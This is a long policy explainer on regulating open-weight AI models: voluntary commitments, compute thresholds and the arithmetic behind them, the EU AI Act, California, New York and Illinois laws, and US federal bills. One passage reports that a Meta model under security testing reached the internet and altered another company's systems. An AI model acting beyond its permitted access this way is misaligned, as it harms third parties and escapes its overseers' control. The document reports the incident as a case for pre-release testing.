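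An insurer that covered claims against developers could charge careless ones more, which would put a price on risk before anything went wrong. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to set minimum standards and police each other. Members would have a reason to inspect each other's work because they would pay for each other's accidents. But there is little to insure until the law makes developers liable, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk of a model that thousands of strangers can retrain.

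Developers could also agree on standards without an insurer, but in the United States antitrust law is an obstacle. Felstead (2025) warns that joint safety testing and information sharing could bring antitrust scrutiny, because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like an agreement to restrict supply. Felstead surveys ways to exempt safety work while leaving the rest of competition law intact. Nvidia launched its Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the July letter, which shows that companies can organise quickly around open models. According to Axios' *AI+* (2026), the alliance called for open research and regulatory support for those models.

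### How well developers have kept their promises

Companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on promises they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. They included Meta, the member best known for publishing model weights. The scores rest on public information, so a company may have done more than it disclosed. Many of the promises were vague, and the White House had set up no way to check them.

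In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories, including some that joined later, promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, still showed six signatories without a framework in December 2025. Five of the six publish model weights: Mistral, MiniMax, 01.AI, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Meta had published one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among the original sixteen.

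Open-weight developers have sometimes taken precautions without any such promise. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, and Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. Both companies gave something up, but each decided for itself how much caution was enough.

The closed labs published more commitments but later loosened some important ones. According to Axios, reviewers for the safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their systems reached specified levels of danger. The race models help explain why. A company that pauses alone bears the full burden, and its rivals may slow down only a little. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than applying the same rule to all labs.

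The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on development speed. Audits could still help. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs offset part of the reduction by racing faster.

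Competition and voluntary standards have therefore produced some useful work, especially at companies with a reputation to protect, but not a minimum standard that every developer follows. The companies that publish the strongest open models are among those with the weakest formal commitments.

### Do closed labs want rules that shut out rivals?

Even a market that sets poor standards might be better than rules written by the companies with most to gain from them. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks compared Anthropic's proposed regulator to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. Sacks argues that models would wait in line for approval while Chinese developers carried on. ComplexDiscovery reports a related argument from nearly 200 startups, which told the Trump administration two days before the July letter that banning Chinese open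 models would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American suppliers.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop "bad actors". He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He wants controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

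Amodei also accepted much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disputed the claim that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as the most likely exception.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while attacking everything that makes open models good. Masnick regards distillation as learning from other people's results, and notes that the closed labs trained their own models on whatever text they could get. This is a fair objection to calling all distillation theft, but it does not address whether a capable model should be tested before release.

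The positions on both sides fit commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones became scarcer. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms that signed the letter invest in startups that cannot afford the best closed models. OpenAI and Google also signed, which is harder to explain this way because they sell mostly closed models. Masnick thinks they joined because coverage of the letter was focusing on their absence.

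A company's position on a rule that would bind it too is better evidence than its motives. According to Axios, Anthropic backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those duties. The stricter bill would have bound Anthropic too, which counts against the idea that it only wants to burden others.

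A safety rule can protect large companies from smaller competitors even if its supporters don't intend it to. If testing cost $5 million per model, a company valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was in May, could easily afford it, while a small developer might give up. Fortune replies to Sacks that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That addresses the concern about the industry as a whole, but an industry can thrive with few companies in it. Exempting weaker models and paying for tests with public funds would reduce the burden on small developers more directly. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to design a rule carefully, but it gives little reason to assume that buyers will hold developers to adequate safety standards.

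### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

The closed labs want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbor, meaning legal protection for specified kinds of cooperation, so that they can work together against security threats and the theft of their models. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed that a lab claiming this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

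The bargain addresses two failures by removing the legal obstacle to shared safety work and rewarding developers for some of the benefits that open models give to other people. In the worked example, the value of legal protection could turn model B's $5 million loss into a gain, while the evaluation should stop model A. Regular releases would also make it harder for labs to use their new freedom to cooperate as cover for keeping prices high, because other companies could host the published models and undercut the labs' prices.

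An American safe harbor would work only if labs valued its protection enough to cooperate. A lab could decline if it expected to lose more from distillation than it gained from cooperating, and Chinese developers would be unaffected because they have no use for the protection. Evaluators would also come under pressure to pass models, because failing one would disrupt a schedule that customers had planned around.

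## How does a compute threshold work, and why measure compute?

Governments that have set special rules for powerful models have mostly identified those models by their training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this choice in detail, but claims only that compute is the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

### Estimating training compute

Two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

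training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Processing the token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, so the estimate is

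6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The model therefore exceeds the European threshold but would have fallen below the American one.

Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a component called a router picks a few of the model's many smaller networks (the experts) to process each token. The formula counts only the active parameters, those the model uses on a given token. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a training compute of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting all its parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both.

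A developer can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports examples of both methods from the European Commission's guidelines. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives the Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which the Commission puts at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That implies about 490 trillion operations per chip per second.

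Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters from the published files, but outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's figure for the number of training tokens.

People also disagree about which computation to count, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed standard. The EU's AI Act counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that regulators could not remeasure a model every time somebody fine-tuned it. The argument about remeasuring still holds, especially for open models with thousands of altered versions, but the 1% estimate is out of date, since Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much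 more post-training. Neither approach counts the computation used to run a finished model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) found no legal threshold that does.

### From compute to ability

Counting operations is useful only if the total indicates what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. They measured each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text. As training compute rises, loss on text the model has not seen falls smoothly. A common form of the law is

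loss ≈ E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find the other constants by experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose study Heim and Koessler cite, estimated both exponents at around 0.3. With ten times the compute, a developer can increase parameters and data about 3.2 times each, which cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 30%. Another cut of 30% takes another tenfold increase.

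These diminishing returns explain why regulators set thresholds in powers of ten. They also mean that small measurement errors matter little. Heim and Koessler add that the compute used for leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, so a difference of 10% or 20% would amount to only a few weeks of growth.

Ability is harder to predict than loss. Pistillo and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums right until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are marked. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides steady progress until the model starts getting whole answers right. Pistillo and colleagues reply that whole answers are often what matters. The same applies to misuse, because an exploit that almost works does no damage. A regulator can therefore expect a model trained with ten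 times the compute to be more capable, but cannot tell from the compute alone which dangerous things it will be able to do.

The risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well prepared their targets are. Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute is only loosely tied to what a model can do, which is itself only loosely tied to harm.

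### Why regulators use it anyway

One advantage of measuring compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before a large training run starts, because it has to plan the run and reserve the chips. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to a passage in the AI Act that gives this planning as the reason developers should know in advance that they will cross the threshold. Early notice matters more for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights.

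Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that trains a model with less compute to avoid a rule generally gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable. Counting parameters would be even simpler than counting operations, but a mixture-of-experts design can add parameters without adding much ability.

Heim and Koessler also argue that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves.

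Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares developers who have little of it. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out how much. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed that an H100 chip runs at 40% of its top speed, which makes about 2.9 × 10^18 operations an hour, and that it costs $2 an hour to rent:

| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 3.47 million | 34.7 million |
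| Rent | $6.9 million | $69 million |
| Rent plus half again for bugs and failed runs | $10.4 million | $104 million |

Few universities or young companies could pay for the computing in even one training run at 10^25 operations, and staff and earlier experiments cost extra. For those that can, the choice of threshold matters a great deal. If the required tests cost $5 million, they would add about 50% to the computing bill of a developer just above 10^25, but only about 5% to the bill of one just above 10^26.

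This protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued for a decade, a training run that cost $10.4 million at the start would cost less than $400,000 at the end, and a threshold that once covered only rich companies would also cover many small ones.

### A filter before closer inspection

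Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should be a first filter. It sets aside the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and identifies the rest for regulators and developers to examine. Tests and risk assessments then determine what precautions each of those models needs. Copyright, discrimination and liability law should apply regardless of a model's compute.

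They reason that a crude measure should lead only to duties that are light or that regulators can lift later, and that a more burdensome or final decision needs better evidence. Regulators in other fields work this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and makes a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful.

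On the same principle, crossing the threshold could require a developer to finish testing a model before publishing its weights, but could not by itself justify a ban on publishing them.

The AI Act works partly as a filter of this kind. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most advanced, and therefore to pose "systemic risk". Regulators can correct mistakes they notice in either direction. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model that is below the threshold but has an equivalent impact.

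ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes Sara Hooker, then head of research at the nonprofit lab of the AI company Cohere, who saw "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Heim and Koessler accept some of Hooker's points but answer that she neglects the difference between using compute as a filter and using it as a final judgement. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold only triggers tests, the developer could still use the model after testing it. Horowitz's objection is much stronger against a rule that forbids training or releasing such a model.

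Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raised the more practical objection that developers were already doing more with smaller models, and that a widely used model could do more harm than a larger one with few users. A threshold that misses dangerous models is a more serious problem than one that catches harmless models, because nobody inspects the models that fall below it.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

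Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure and what they are good for:

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^25 FLOP | Choosing which models to inspect |
| Capability | Results of tests on the model | Ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats | Deciding when a model needs more safety measures |
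| Risk | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | A limit on how much a model may raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime | Helping to set the capability thresholds |

They argue that compute alone should never decide whether a developer may release a model, because it is too indirect a measure of harm. A rule based only on compute would treat two models trained with the same compute alike, even if one knew far less about pathogens because its developer had filtered biology out of the training data.

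A risk threshold is the most direct of the three, and other industries use them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But AI has little history from which to calculate such figures. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

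Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that society, preferably through a regulator, first decide how much risk it will accept. Experts would then trace how a model could contribute to a particular harm, such as a biological attack, and estimate how capable the model would have to be to push the risk over that limit. That level of capability becomes the threshold. A model above it may go ahead only with enough safeguards to bring the risk back within the limit.

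This last condition matters for open weights because most safeguards don't survive publication. For the same accepted level of risk, the capability threshold for publishing a model may therefore have to be lower than the one for selling access to it. If equally capable weights are already available, however, publishing the model adds less risk, which would justify a higher threshold. Training compute doesn't show whether a model's safeguards would survive publication or whether equally capable weights are already available.

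Some people want to use compute as more than a filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests should not be the primary threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. Tests do miss risks, which is a good reason to require broad testing and some precautions for every model above the compute threshold, including models that pass. It is a weaker reason to base the final decision on compute, which gives even less information about a particular danger than an imperfect test does.

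### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Companies proposed compute thresholds before governments adopted them. In May 2023, OpenAI suggested that governance of "superintelligence" start with a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute. Three days later, Microsoft said a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for deciding which models to regulate. Pistillo and colleagues cite both proposals, along with several from academics and policy researchers that year.

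President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first government threshold at 10^26 operations. That was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had reached it. ABC News reports that the threshold was meant to separate existing systems from a more powerful next generation. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

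California's legislature used 10^26 as the threshold in SB 1047 and added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, argued that existing public models had been tested for highly hazardous abilities and, based on the evidence, could not cause critical harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but that July *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still described 10^26 as the standard for extra scrutiny.

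According to the European Commission, the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, which included GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, and future models at least as capable. The two thresholds therefore reflect different decisions about which models to examine, and neither comes from an experiment showing that danger begins at that point.

A compute threshold set to capture only the most advanced models comes to cover others over time. Clark predicted in March 2024 that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to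 changing the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper chips bring in more small developers, and models just above the threshold may turn out to be harmless. Both are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold that moves automatically, for example to a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but as the largest models grew, older ones would no longer be covered, whether or not they had become any safer.

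### What crossing the line can trigger

The mildest consequence is that the developer must tell the government it is training or has trained a large model. Biden's order also required developers to report how they protected the weights from theft and what their safety tests had found. It did not require them to run the tests, but a company with no results to report would have looked careless.

A threshold can also trigger compulsory tests and precautions, as it does in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers. A developer can predict how much compute it will use, so a government can require an audit before training begins.

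Some American proposals used compute thresholds to decide which models needed a licence. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have required notice, evaluation and a licence before deployment. Under the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, developers of models in a lower compute tier would have had to register them and run standard tests. Developers of models in a higher tier would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training or deployment.

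The strictest proposals ban training above a compute ceiling, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety project or a model with strong evidence of safety. A government could instead apply the ceiling only to publication, so that developers could train larger models and sell access to them but not release the weights. Such a rule would be simple to state, but it would ban release outright on the basis of a crude measure. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have kept Llama 3.1 405B closed whatever its safety tests had found.

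## What does the law now ask of a developer who publishes weights?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States bans developers from publishing a model's weights based on how much compute was used to train it. The EU requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce serious risks, whether the weights are open or closed. California sets a higher compute threshold, above which developers must disclose information and report dangerous incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, but several bills in Congress would let it block a release.

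### The EU's basic duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to anyone who develops a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, and offers it in the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Uploading weights to a public download site counts as offering them in the EU, so the Act also covers developers in Beijing and San Francisco who do this.

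Since August 2025, these developers have had to:

- keep technical documentation ready for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Open-source developers need only the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large users to make a separate agreement. Many models that people call open therefore do not qualify. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, and Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting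 businesses to make a deal with Moonshot.

Losing the exemption adds some paperwork for a developer but does not stop it from publishing. Every developer must provide the data summary, which may be the more sensitive duty because most companies that publish weights disclose little about their training data.

### Heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP

Above 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk, the open-source exemption no longer applies. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that the EU counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights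 among these risks, while American state laws focus on mass casualties and very costly damage.

These duties apply to both open and closed models, but they are harder to meet with open weights. A developer that publishes its weights has to show that the model is safe enough without outside filters, monitoring or account bans, perhaps because the developer removed dangerous material from the training data. If it cannot show this, the duty to reduce risk may in practice require it to keep the weights private.

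Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. The code's security commitments cover a model's weights only until the developer publishes them, and they exempt any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is based on marginal risk, since someone who stole the weaker model would gain little beyond what they could already download for free.

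The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, using criteria such as its size, training data, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That test suits a closed service better than an open model, whose users can download the weights without registering. For an open model, the Commission would probably have to rely on evidence of what the model can do.

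### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who changes a published model can legally become its developer. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a change that uses one-third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, that is roughly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Renting the chips for that much compute would cost nearly $9 million at the prices Clark used in 2024.

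This rule exempts the hospital or software company that fine-tunes a model for its own work. It also exempts the people who do most to make a model dangerous, because removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute that would trigger the rule. Those people do not have to give the Commission a risk assessment, though other laws may apply to what they do next.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A recall order would bind the developer of an open model but would not affect private copies.

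### SB 1047 and its shutdown duty

SB 1047, a California bill that came close to becoming law, was stricter than any law an American state has today. Before training a model above the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released or used a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

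CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Open-weight developers objected that they could not switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Legislators narrowed the duty before passing the bill, so that a developer had to be able to stop only the training run and any copies under its own control, which excluded downloaded copies.

The bill would also have required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent "derivatives" of its model from causing critical harm. Derivatives included copies that other people had fine-tuned using no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer would therefore have had to guard against the low-compute alterations that criminals are most likely to make. This supports Nobel and colleagues' view that open-weight frontier models could not have met the bill's requirements, even though the shutdown duty itself did not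 rule them out.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also agreed that California could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and commissioned an expert report on alternatives. A year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold, but it required disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have restricted releases. CSIS finds no shutdown duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

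### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its duties apply to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Others apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year:

| Provision of SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations |
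|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model, covering such things as its intended uses and restrictions | All |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | All |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of any outside testers' role to the report | Revenue above $500 million |
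| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Revenue above $500 million |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Revenue above $500 million |

Short summaries of the law can omit this division. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, lists the results of risk assessments among the report's contents, but the statute requires them only from large developers. As the last row shows, a smaller developer has to report an incident, but the statute's civil penalties do not apply if it fails to.

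The statute's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, do not distinguish between open and closed models. "Deploying" a model includes making it available to someone else for use or modification, so publishing weights triggers the same report as launching a paid service. The required safety framework must cover the security of *unreleased* weights, which leaves a developer free to release them. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

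SB 53 affects how a developer can argue about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find somewhere other than in another AI model of this kind. A developer could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's open model.

The law sets no level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. Each large developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks its framework. If the framework allowed the release of a very dangerous model, the developer could disclose the risk, publish the model and still comply with SB 53.

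### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a version much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that California, New York and Illinois had all enacted their laws by October.

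Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws and finds that each defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 threshold and applies a revenue test only to "large" developers. A company with little revenue can therefore have some duties in all three states. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
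| Outside audit of large developers | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |

Earlier versions of the California and New York bills required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. Illinois kept it, which matters for open weights because an auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework before a release. But an audit done after the weights are published can improve only the next release.

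The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory disclosure the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is persuasive for closed models, because their developers can act on what they and others learn after release. For open models, disclosure helps most if outsiders get the information before the weights are released, but the states let developers publish the report and the model at the same time.

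### What the US government requires

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study open weights but did not restrict them. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring the risks and preparing to act if they grew. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department also issued an export rule that covered model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. In May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

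Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself, changed the administration's attitude to testing. After the model's restricted release in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but the executive order that followed in June made the reviews voluntary. The programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

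MacCarthy considers this exclusion a mistake and gives Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why this should exempt that version from the same testing.

Testers can examine an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy's answer, that people can also fine-tune or distil closed models, is weaker because the developer of a closed model can watch for both and close accounts.

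Cooperation is also only partly voluntary, since MacCarthy points out that a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention. On 12 June the government showed that it was willing to use such measures when it ordered Anthropic to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could comply because it controlled access to both models.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that frontier developers have until 31 December to hire the outside auditors promised in the White House accord of September 2026. Reuters' list of participating companies includes Meta, which publishes some of its weights, but no Chinese developers.

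### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed everything from disclosure to licensing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The main proposals on frontier models would affect open weights in different ways:

| Proposal | Stage | What it would mean for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | No open-source release unless the developer takes part in federal testing |
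| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Disclosure when a developer deploys a model, and a study of how secure weights are |
| FRONTIER Act, first version | Introduced in July 2026 | Disclosure, and possibly a new risk assessment when a developer releases the weights of an existing model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Government tests before deployment, with power to block a release |
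| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December 2026 | Government approval before release |

The Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is the most explicit about open weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would prohibit deployment, explicitly including open-source release, by developers who don't comply.

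Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a milder approach in the Great American AI Act. Their draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists conditions on release among the state rules that would be suspended. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that states could still regulate how companies distribute AI products after deployment. Publishing weights both releases a model and distributes it, so courts might have to decide whether a state rule on open weights would be suspended.

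### How the FRONTIER Act would treat a release

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier-model part of their draft into a separate bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records as introduced on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts developers above it into tiers, based on their finances over the previous three years:

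| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each model and report incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess whether risks are under control |

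*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier. It welcomes the new tiers because the earlier draft would have let a well-funded lab with no revenue train a frontier model without any obligations. Under the new tiers, such a lab would have to publish reports but would still be exempt from the safety framework and audit requirements, however much it spent, because the "large" tier requires both revenue and spending.

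The bill lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer that sells access to a model for six months and then decides to publish the weights might therefore have to produce a new report. This is a sensible way to handle staged release, because a risk assessment that relied on filters and account bans is of little use for judging a model without them.

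For very large developers, the licensed assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor could count benefits that the developer cannot charge for, such as research by people who download the model. In the earlier invented example, model A would fail this test and model B would pass. These benefits and risks are hard to estimate, and the bill leaves the methods to the assessors and the regulator who licenses them.

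The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. An order could keep dangerous weights private only if it was issued before the developer published them.

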